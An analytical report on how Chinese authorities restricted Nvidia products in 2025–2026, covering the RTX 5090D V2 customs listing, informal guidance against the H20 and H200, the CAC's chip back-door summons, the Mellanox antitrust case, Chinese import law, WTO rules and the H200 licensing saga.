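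There is a financial reason too, because Nvidia charges much more for cards with more memory. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* compares the RTX 5090 with a professional card that has the same chip configuration and 52 GB more memory. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, and the professional card was listed at $17,999 in November 2026. That $16,000 gap overstates what the extra memory costs, because the cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States had passed $5,000 by September. Measured from that price, the gap is about $13,000.

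Refitters have fitted the unrestricted card with more than 48 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reports a 96 GB version listed for less than $4,000, about 65% of the cost of an unmodified card. That price is oddly low for a card with three times the original's memory, and a listing doesn't prove that the seller can deliver a working card.

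### How widely AI developers used it

Peddie calls the V2 "unsuitable for serious AI training or inference workloads" because of its reduced memory, but he gives no measurements. However, a columnist for the Chinese site Kdnet, quoted by Asia Times, wrote that many Chinese AI developers were using it for both training and inference because they couldn't get Nvidia's stronger chips. The Financial Times also reported that AI developers had used the card, according to a summary in Particle.news' *China Reportedly Blocks Nvidia's RTX 5090D V2 at Customs During TrumpXi Summit*. When the V2 came out, nine months before the ban, Tom's Hardware called AI the primary use for these cards in China.

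Peddie is right about training large models, because the V2 has too little memory and no fast links between cards. He is wrong about inference, unless "serious" means only the largest models. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, which at 4 bits each would fill the memory of fourteen V2s and leave no room for conversations. But a company can run a mid-sized model for its own staff, or adapt one to its own documents, with one card or a few. The claim that developers used the V2 for training is plausible if it refers to this kind of adaptation.

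Mujtaba reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com offered the V2 on a page for AI GPUs, which it took down after the media noticed. This is indirect evidence of demand, since it shows that a large retailer expected AI customers for the card, but it doesn't show how many bought it.

Two related products suggest that such demand can be large. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several Chinese companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000D workstation chips before their government told them to stop. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that buyers were putting the unrestricted gaming card into servers on a large scale. But both products are better suited to AI than the V2, so their popularity can't be used to estimate the V2's sales.

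AI developers probably used the V2 in meaningful numbers, but there is no good way to tell whether they bought a tenth of the cards or most of them. Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model, and even a sales figure for the V2 would include cards bought by gamers.

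## How Beijing keeps Nvidia products out

Chinese officials had been working to keep out Nvidia's data-centre chips for about ten months when customs reportedly listed the RTX 5090D V2. They published very little about this effort. Regulators privately told large companies what not to buy, and customs officers then searched shipments for the same products.

### Informal guidance to large buyers

Informal guidance is an instruction that officials give companies without publishing a rule, for example in a meeting or a written notice. Notebookcheck calls it "window guidance", originally a term for central banks' private instructions to commercial banks.

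Chinese officials pressed companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, soon after the US government said it would allow sales of the chip again. On 15 July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. Chinese regulators found his remarks "insulting", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, then worked with the industry ministry and the state planning commission to discourage purchases. Notebookcheck writes that within a week the CAC had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders.

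Reports from August disagree about how strict the guidance was. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes notices that discouraged use of the chip, most strongly for government or national security work. *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, describes meetings where officials asked Tencent, ByteDance and others why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones. *China urges local firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips over security concerns* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the CAC had told more than a dozen companies to suspend purchases until it finished a security investigation.

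These accounts could all be right, since several agencies were talking to different companies over several weeks. Without a published text, nobody outside the meetings can check them. Even questions from regulators about their orders led some companies to plan cuts, according to a Financial Times report cited by Gulf Daily News.

None of these reports mentions a law forbidding private companies from buying the H20. Companies presumably comply because they depend on the same regulators in other matters, such as how they handle users' data. Officials can reverse the guidance simply by telling companies at the next meeting that they may buy. Nvidia would learn of the change only when orders came in. In January 2026 officials used the same method against the H200, asking some companies to halt orders, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*.

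### The dispute over back doors in the H20

On 31 July 2025 the CAC also publicly summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way to get into or control a device. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track H20s and switch them off remotely. The CAC based the summons on China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025).

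To justify its suspicion, the CAC said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature and that US lawmakers wanted such functions in exported chips. In May, two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling, but the bill had not advanced. Neither reason is evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

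Nvidia denied it immediately, then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, directed at Washington as much as Beijing. The post argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It distinguishes kill switches from features like "find my phone", which are optional and under the user's control.

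Outsiders can't easily inspect everything in a modern chip and its firmware, so a manufacturer's denial isn't conclusive. But the CAC published no technical finding with its summons, and it acted about two weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume. The security concern may have been sincere, since American politicians were proposing to track chips. It also gave officials a reason they could state publicly for discouraging purchases.

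The CAC has a more formal procedure, the cybersecurity review. In May 2023 it announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed such a review, stated the legal basis for its decision, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. With the H20, the CAC announced a summons but did not publish the instructions to buyers. A year later, Nvidia told investors that the government's questions had discouraged customers and that it would answer any further questions.

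### The order against the RTX Pro 6000D

In mid-September 2025, after acting against the H20, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders for it. Some of the companies had already started verification work with makers of Nvidia-based servers, according to Bloomberg Government.

The ban's cost to Nvidia is uncertain. Several companies had reportedly planned to buy tens of thousands of units, but a Reuters article carried by LexisNexis describes demand as tepid. Both could be true if a few large companies wanted the product and most others did not.

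Reports also differ on which products the order covered. The Financial Times first wrote in September that it applied to "all" Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word, and Bloomberg Government corrected its own summary as a result. Yet the newspaper's October article, *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, again says that the CAC told companies to stop ordering and testing all Nvidia products. The corrected September version is more reliable, because the newspaper narrowed it deliberately and the October article mentions the order only in passing. If the broader version were right, ByteDance and Alibaba would have had to stop buying the RTX 5090D V2 eight months before customs reportedly banned it.

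### Customs inspections from autumn 2025

The instruction to a dozen technology companies didn't bind the thousands of others that can buy chips from distributors. In the autumn, customs began enforcing the guidance at the border. Teams of officers strictly checked chip shipments at major ports in coordination with the CAC, three people told the Financial Times. The officers looked first for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls.

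One of the three people said that customs later extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports FT reports* describes the extension more narrowly, as covering chips that breach US export controls. Under both accounts, Chinese customs was now intercepting goods that the United States had forbidden its companies to send. Under the first, officers could also stop a graphics card that Nvidia had exported legally.

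Customs had previously done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duties. The Financial Times estimated that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in three months of 2025. In the new campaign, officers also checked whether companies had made false declarations in the past. They investigated Tower Research, an American trading firm, for allegedly smuggling hardware that included advanced chips.

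Customs can run such a campaign without a new rule because it already has the power to open shipments and check declarations. An importer with correct papers may face only a delay, but a long one is costly when a chip loses value every few months. Customs can end the campaign simply by reassigning the officers.

### Limits on chips in data centres

Other measures apply when a company installs its chips. In late 2025 the government issued guidance that new data-centre projects with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips, according to the Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. This is stricter than the H20 guidance because it excludes all foreign chips. It also covers many projects, since any amount of public money is enough. The government can enforce it simply by withholding the money. The guidance does not cover a company that pays for the whole data centre itself, though regulators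 may still tell it what to buy.

Energy-efficiency standards could keep Nvidia's chips out without naming a country or a company. Nvidia told investors that a Chinese agency had announced an action plan with standards for AI chips in new and renovated data centres. The standards concern computing performance per watt and performance relative to memory bandwidth.

The H20 does badly on both measures because Nvidia cut its computing power but kept its memory fast. With the US measure, total processing performance, the sums are:

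- H20: 2,368 ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 0.6 per unit of bandwidth, and 2,368 ÷ 400 watts = 6 per watt
- H200: 15,832 ÷ 4,800 GB/s = 3.3 per unit of bandwidth, and 15,832 ÷ 700 watts = 23 per watt

A Chinese minimum between these values would admit the H200 and exclude the H20. Because the US limits cap computing power, Nvidia might be unable to design a chip that meets both those limits and a Chinese minimum of this kind. Nvidia describes this as a possibility if US controls changed and it returned to the market, not as the reason it is shut out now. Beijing could remove the conflict by changing the required ratios. The standards would not apply to a graphics card in a gamer's PC or a small company's workstation.

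### The Mellanox antitrust case

The antitrust case arose from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work together. The companies needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which was worried about their combined strength. SAMR put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators at 95% to 100%, and Mellanox's share of one networking market there at 80% to 85%. A company that dominates two neighbouring markets can force customers who want one product to buy the other too.

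SAMR approved the $6.9 billion deal in April 2020 with seven conditions, two of which it kept secret. *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), by the law firm Akin Gump, says the regulator had never before redacted conditions from such a decision. The public conditions required Nvidia not to tie the products together, to keep them compatible with rivals' hardware and to go on supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Nvidia also had to let customers buy up to a year's supply in advance. Akin Gump thought this condition was partly meant to protect them if the US tightened its export restrictions.

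Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia began selling less powerful versions there. China's market regulator, SAMR, opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, the same month Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the anti-monopoly law and the conditions of its 2020 approval of Nvidia's Mellanox acquisition, as Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported. The statement was one sentence long and mentioned no penalty, according to PBS.

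According to Nvidia, the main source for SAMR's reasoning, the regulator found that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them products degraded to comply with US export controls. If so, Nvidia could not have satisfied both governments, because it needed a licence to export the chips that would have ended the discrimination.

SAMR can argue that Nvidia promised equal treatment and Chinese customers received worse chips than others did. Nvidia can answer that it sold the best products the law allowed, and that Washington caused the unequal treatment. The stockpiling condition arguably helps Nvidia. If Akin Gump is right about its purpose, in 2020 SAMR foresaw new US restrictions and dealt with them by letting customers buy early. SAMR would have had little reason to do that if the conditions already obliged Nvidia to supply the same chips regardless of US law.

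The possible fine is modest for a company of Nvidia's size. Fortune (2025) puts it at 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China, while an AI-generated timeline from Caixin Global (2025) gives a limit of 10% of the previous year's revenue under the law as amended in 2022. Caixin puts Nvidia's Chinese revenue in fiscal 2023 at $5.8 billion, so these rates would mean a fine of $58 million to $580 million, although SAMR would use a different year. A fine based on worldwide revenue would be far larger, but according to Caixin, the American chip maker Qualcomm's 2015 fine was based on its sales in China. An order restricting Nvidia's networking business, which Nvidia lists among the possible outcomes, could do more damage than a fine.

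SAMR announced its finding during US-Chinese trade talks in Madrid, and Fortune reported that analysts saw the announcement as an attempt to gain leverage. An unfinished case can provide leverage because the regulator can still impose a penalty, accept new promises or take no further action.

*US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAMR had published no final decision as of 3 December 2026. From April 2026 Nvidia could ask SAMR to lift the conditions, but they bind the company until SAMR formally removes them. On 2 December John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia had also agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win the approval. He cited a closed-door interview with Nvidia's general counsel and did not identify the technology. Reuters could not establish whether this was one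 of the two secret conditions. Moolenaar's claim would fit a rumour Akin Gump mentioned in 2020 that SAMR wanted the companies to keep their research separate.

The case has not stopped any shipments. It is also hard to reconcile with the other measures, because SAMR objects that Nvidia sells China inferior chips while other agencies tell Chinese companies not to buy them.

### How Chinese law treats banned imports

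China's Foreign Trade Law and the regulations under it divide imports into three groups. Prohibited goods may not enter. Restricted goods need a licence or a place within a quota. Everything else may enter freely, although some products need an automatic licence that the government uses to monitor trade.

Chinese law lets the government prohibit imports to protect national security, the public interest or human health, among other reasons. It has also long let the government restrict imports, but not prohibit them, to develop a domestic industry. A complete ban on the RTX 5090D V2 would therefore be easier to justify as a security measure than as help for Chinese chip makers.

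The commerce ministry, together with other departments, normally decides on these prohibitions, and customs enforces them. The regulations require the ministry to publish its catalogues. For restricted goods, it must do so at least 21 days before the rule takes effect or, in an emergency, by the day it takes effect. Existing catalogues of prohibited imports list kinds of goods, such as tiger bone, waste and certain used machinery, so one company's graphics card would be an unusual entry.

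China publishes similar catalogues for exports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 edition of one that covers technologies. It has a list of technologies banned from export and a longer list of those whose export is restricted. Readers can compare editions to see what the government added.

The government can also ban a single company's products openly. In March 2025 the commerce ministry barred the American company Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China after adding it to a public list of "unreliable entities". Global Trade Alert also classifies the measure against the RTX 5090D V2 as specific to one firm, but could not identify a legal instrument for it.

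Customs services keep internal lists of shipments to stop and search, and they have good reason to hide them from smugglers. Officers can use such a list to hold a box of graphics cards, but on a plain reading of the regulations, it doesn't turn a freely importable product into a prohibited one. Customs may have been carrying out an unpublished decision by a higher authority, or it may have used an internal list to impose a ban that legally requires a published catalogue.

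Customs treats goods already on their way to China differently depending on whether they are legally prohibited or restricted. Under China's rules on customs penalties, officers order prohibited goods back out of the country and can fine the importer up to 1 million yuan, about $140,000. If restricted goods arrive without a licence, customs does not release them and can fine the importer up to 30% of their value. A company that shipped its cards before 15 May could not have known it risked either penalty. The risk is smaller for stock in Hong Kong, where Nvidia warehouses many of its products, because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory. A distributor there can keep the cards or try to sell them elsewhere.

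Shops can keep selling cards that have already cleared customs unless the government issues another rule to stop them. Customs can still audit an importer for three years after the goods clear, so a company that misdescribed its cards remains at risk. Importers can challenge customs decisions through an administrative review or in court, but this is harder if the only decision is an internal list they have never seen.

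### World Trade Organization rules

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds WTO members, lets governments tax imports but generally forbids them to ban or limit imports, whether through quotas, licences or "other measures". Article X requires governments to publish trade rules and not to enforce a new import restriction before publishing it. When China joined, it also promised to enforce only published trade measures. An unpublished customs ban on the RTX 5090D V2 would be hard to reconcile with that promise, whatever the reason for the ban.

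Informal guidance can also break trade rules. In 1988 a GATT panel examined how the Japanese government had pressed its chip makers not to export below certain prices. Japan argued that companies were free to ignore the guidance, but the panel ruled that non-binding measures could count as restrictions if companies had strong enough incentives to comply and the system depended on government action. China's instructions to ByteDance and Alibaba would probably meet that test if the reports are accurate.

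It is less clear whether WTO rules allow the limit on foreign chips in state-funded data centres. The rules require governments to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once inside the country, but exempt what government agencies buy for their own use. That exemption applies more clearly to a ministry's own servers than to a commercial data centre with a small public grant.

The rule against import bans has exceptions. Article XX covers measures to protect health or public morals, and measures needed to enforce other laws, if they are not disguised protectionism. Article XXI lets a government protect its essential security interests, including in a "war or other emergency in international relations". China would most likely rely on Article XXI. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022, another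 panel found that tension between the United States and China over Hong Kong was not serious enough to count as one.

A WTO complaint against the ban is still unlikely. The United States defends its own chip controls on security grounds, and China challenged those controls at the WTO in December 2022 under the same general rules. A US win against China's ban would strengthen China's argument against the American controls. Taiwan, where Nvidia has its GPUs made, is a WTO member and could also complain. But the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a government that loses can usually block the result by appealing.

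### How the May listing compares

| Measure | Did the government announce it? | Who has to comply | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from July 2025 | No | Large technology companies | H20, later H200 |
| CAC summons, July 2025 | Yes | Nvidia | H20 |
| CAC order, September 2025 | No | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | RTX Pro 6000D |
| Port inspections, autumn 2025 | No | Importers | H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, then other advanced chips |
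| Limit on state-funded data centres | No; Reuters reported it | Companies building with state money | All foreign AI chips |
| Mellanox case | Yes, but without a final decision | Nvidia | GPU accelerators and networking equipment |
| Customs listing, May 2026 | No | Every importer | RTX 5090D V2 |

Much of the May ban followed earlier practice. Customs had been searching for Nvidia's China-only products since the autumn, and its list apparently already contained the H20 and H200. The lack of a public notice was normal for this campaign. The move towards graphics cards also had a precedent in the RTX Pro 6000D, part of a line of workstation cards closely related to the RTX 5090.

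Unlike officials' earlier measures, which had not affected gamers and small studios, the ban blocked a consumer product. The official discouragement that Nvidia describes in its August 2026 filing concerns its data-centre products. In the same filing, Nvidia says that at the end of July, more than two months after the reported ban, it could still ship gaming and workstation GPUs to China if they needed no US licence. It does not name any model. The statement is consistent with a ban on one card while others, such as the RTX 5080, continued to enter, but it would be misleading if China had blocked gaming cards in general.

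The listing also reached buyers whom the CAC had no practical way to instruct individually. Officials can call a meeting of the few dozen companies that buy most data-centre chips, but shops and online marketplaces sold the RTX 5090D V2 to gamers, studios and small AI developers. The listing let officials stop shipments at the port without having to ask each buyer to choose another card.

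## The H200: licensed by Washington, held up in China

When Chinese customs reportedly listed the RTX 5090D V2 in May 2026, Nvidia had held American licences to sell a far stronger chip, the H200, to Chinese companies for about three months but had earned nothing from the licences. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. About three weeks after the quarter ended, it announced that it had stopped shipping them.

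| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Washington | Trump approved H200 sales in principle |
| 13 January 2026 | Washington | BIS opened H200 applications to case-by-case review |
| Mid-January | Beijing | Customs reportedly told agents that the H200 could not enter |
| 28 to 30 January | Beijing | Officials reportedly approved purchases by four companies, with conditions to follow |
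| From February | Washington | BIS granted licences for specific customers |
| 20 May | Nvidia | The company reported its results and had no revenue from the licences |
| July | Beijing | Officials reportedly offered limited permissions for training |
| Quarter to 26 July | Nvidia | Hopper shipments to China were under 1% of data-centre revenue |
| August | Beijing | ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each |
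| Quarter to 25 October | Nvidia | Licensed Hopper sales to China reached $2.4 billion |
| 16 November | Washington | New rules restricted chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers |
| 17 November | Nvidia | The company said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China |

### The American half of an order

Exporting H200s to China requires a licence from BIS. Until January 2026, BIS refused licences for chips of this class to China by default. Under its January rule, it reviews each application individually if several conditions are met. Nvidia has to certify that American customers have enough H200s, and the computing power it ships to China in these chips may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to show that it has adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

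By May, Washington had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, to buy up to 100,000 H200 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which relays a Financial Times report.

Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source whose figures imply that a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market in autumn 2025. That is about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, so $30,000 is a reasonable guess for the chip alone.

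At that price, ten full allowances would be worth $30 billion, about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. But Nvidia told investors in August that its licences covered "small amounts" of H200s. Either most of the ten companies had much smaller allowances than ByteDance and Tencent, or Nvidia described a large total as small.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the licence requires Nvidia to send them to the United States for inspection before they go to the customer. This counts as an import, on which the US government charges a 25% tariff. The requirement probably also has a legal purpose, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a tariff on imports raises the same money.

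If Nvidia declares a chip at $30,000, the tariff is $7,500, or $75 million on an order of 10,000. Nvidia told investors it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. It also owes the tariff before the chip reaches Chinese customs, so it has good reason to wait for Beijing's permission before sending an order for inspection.

### The Chinese half

The buyer also needs permission from its own government. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), decides on each H200 purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware. Customs then has to let the chips in.

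In mid-January, within days of the new American rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026) describes this as a temporary halt. On 28 January, three people told Reuters that China had approved its first H200 imports. *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (TRT World, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 in total, and that other companies were waiting for approval.

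DeepSeek received conditional approval from the industry and commerce ministries two days later, while the NDRC was still working out the conditions, according to Ground News' *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* (2026). Huang told reporters that Nvidia had received no orders from these companies and that he believed China was still finalising their licences, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*.

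The January headlines therefore overstated what China had granted. A company with two ministries' approval could still be unable to complete a purchase until the NDRC settled its terms. If Washington later allowed 100,000 chips per company, as reported, three companies could buy 300,000 in total, and at least a quarter of the chips Beijing had supposedly approved could not have been exported under the American licences.

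From February until the summer, most H200 orders licensed by the US stalled before entering China. Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Nvidia is an interested party, but American officials gave a similar account. Greer, the US trade representative, said in May that H200 imports were China's own decision, and in mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped under the licences.

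Washington caused some of the earlier delay. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* refers to eight months of export licences that led to almost no shipments, but that count starts with Trump's announcement in December. Nvidia dates its first licences to February, so it had none for about two of those months.

Weak demand is a less likely explanation for the delay. Nvidia did write that demand for the H200 had "diminished" when it took a charge for unsold stock and supply commitments in the first half of the year. But by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, so Chinese companies evidently wanted the chip. Nvidia was probably describing a fall in the number of orders that Beijing would let it fill.

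### What changed in the summer

In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of H200s, according to a report by The Information cited by AsiaOne. The chips were for training AI models, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half the number reported in January.

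Reuters describes the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese alternatives had yet to match, which makes it useful for training, particularly with Nvidia's software. By admitting it only for that purpose, Chinese officials could help the country's leading AI developers while reserving most of the market for Chinese chip makers. It is unclear how they would check that a company used its H200s only for training, since the same chips can also run finished models.

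Deliveries followed within weeks. On 18 August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. The 10,000 chips were about a tenth of what Washington reportedly allowed each of the two companies. The week before the report, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers that business could resume.

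Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of the H200s outside the mainland. The Standard reported that regulators told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Chips sent to Hong Kong still need an American licence, because US export controls treat the city as part of China, but they don't have to pass mainland customs.

The offer was much less useful than it sounded. Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* said the companies had no data centres in Hong Kong, and Tom's Hardware reported that the territory could not power the chips. At 700 watts each, the 90,000 chips left in one company's allowance would need 63 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

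By early November, several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, one person told Reuters. This matches the amount in the August report, which suggests that officials were using a standard allotment. Small quantities had also reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

### How large the third-quarter sales were

Nvidia's sales of Hopper products to China rose sharply after the summer permissions. In the quarter to 26 July, they were less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. In the next quarter they reached $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. That was 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

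On 26 August, eight days after the Financial Times reported the first deliveries, Nvidia told investors that its outlook still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. The company either didn't expect the permissions to continue or considered them too unpredictable to include in a forecast.

At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Eight companies would have to receive 10,000 each to reach that total, and Reuters' source mentioned only "several". Some of the chips may have gone to Hong Kong, if Nvidia counts sales there as sales to China. The $2.4 billion may also include whole systems and the older H20, because Nvidia's phrase "licensed Hopper data centre products" could cover both. The sales are consistent with the reports of small batches, but they don't show how many chips entered the mainland.

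The Financial Times estimated that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in August, mainly for Chinese customers (cited in Goel, 2026). Reuters reported 600,000 in Hong Kong in November. At $30,000 each, those would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them.

Under the American terms, chips in Hong Kong should already have been inspected in the United States, and the tariff on them should have been paid. The tariff on 600,000 chips declared at $30,000 each would be $4.5 billion, and Nvidia is unlikely to have paid that much on goods it might be unable to deliver. The chips may have reached Hong Kong under some other arrangement, or Nvidia may have declared them at a much lower value. The estimate of 600,000 chips may also be too high. Reuters' sources didn't explain who owned the chips or how they got there.

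### The halt in November

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, announced the halt on the company's earnings call on 17 November. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said, in AsiaOne's transcription. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's outlook for the next quarter again assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. The assumption is a poor guide to actual sales, because Nvidia had also made it in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth of these products there. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped was new.

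Washington had tightened its rules the day before. The new restrictions bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). As described there, they don't withdraw Nvidia's licences to sell chips to China, and news reports on the halt describe the H200 as a product that Washington had approved. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* (2026) mentions the halt and the tighter export curbs in the same headline, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

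Political pressure may have mattered more than the text of the rules. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) notes that Nvidia's sales to China had come under heightened scrutiny.

On the day of the call, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

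Technopolis News concludes that Nvidia chose to end the sales so that it wouldn't irritate Washington further, but the small outlet cites nobody at the company for this. The tariff gave Nvidia a commercial reason to prefer other customers. However, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips on the same terms in the previous quarter, so the tariff alone can't explain why it stopped.

Beijing could have ended the sales without a new order. If the NDRC had approved only about 10,000 chips per company and Nvidia had delivered them, there would have been little left to ship until officials approved more. This would fit the sudden rise in sales and the halt that followed, as well as the unsold stock in Hong Kong and the high prices in the mainland. The stock and the prices both suggest that sales were limited more by approvals than by supply or demand.

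Kress's silence is a small piece of evidence that more was involved than China's restrictions. Nvidia had told investors in August that the Chinese government was restricting H200 sales, and she could have repeated that explanation in November. Something else, such as a board decision or talks with American officials, may have kept her from doing so, or she may have wanted to say as little as possible during a crisis over the company's ties to China.

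Most likely, Nvidia decided on the halt itself and had little to lose because Beijing had kept the trade so small. Pressure in Washington probably influenced the timing, though there is no evidence that the US government ordered the halt. Nvidia could reverse the decision. On 23 November, the board reinstated Huang, who had spent years defending sales to China (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026).

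The halt may not affect every H200 waiting in Hong Kong. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it can keep them there whatever Beijing decides. If Chinese companies have already bought the chips, the buyers mainly need permission from the NDRC and customs to bring them into the mainland.

### Whether China had shut Nvidia out in May

Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. The zero figure was accurate for licensed H200s in May. Anyone who saw both that figure and the customs listing of the RTX 5090D V2 could reasonably have concluded that China was closing its market to all Nvidia products, including graphics cards.

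The H200's later history is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The chip was apparently on the same customs list as the graphics card in May, yet within about three months ByteDance and Tencent had each brought about 10,000 H200s into the mainland. If the report about the list is right, being listed did not rule out imports. Officials could block a product in general but still let companies they favoured import set quantities for an approved purpose.

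China also tightened and eased its refusal several times. Customs turned the H200 away in January, and ministries approved large purchases two weeks later. Those approvals led to no reported deliveries for months, until officials allowed smaller purchases in the summer. Nearly all these changes became public through unnamed sources, often weeks later.

This system of exceptions would be much harder to apply to the RTX 5090D V2, because its many small buyers can't each ask the NDRC for permission. A distributor could in principle apply for them, though it could hardly promise that the cards would go only to buyers or uses that officials favoured. The H200 deliveries therefore show that Beijing could relax a ban on an Nvidia product, but they are weak evidence that it did so for this card.

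## China's own AI chips and graphics cards

When Chinese officials offered companies limited numbers of H200s in July 2026, they wanted inference to run mainly on Chinese processors. By then, Chinese companies were making enough chips for this to be realistic. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34%. Huawei, a telecoms and smartphone company that also designs AI chips, reached 28%. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) attributes these figures to the market researcher IDC.

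China has no comparable substitute for the RTX 5090D V2. Chinese graphics cards are far behind Nvidia's, even though some of the companies that make them sell AI chips successfully.

### How the self-reliance policy works

The Chinese government gives its chip makers capital, steers customers towards them and limits foreign competition for those customers. Much of the capital comes from the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund known as the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. Its third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Chip makers also raise capital on the stock market, as the GPU designer Moore Threads did in Shanghai in December 2025, when it raised 8 billion yuan while still losing money.

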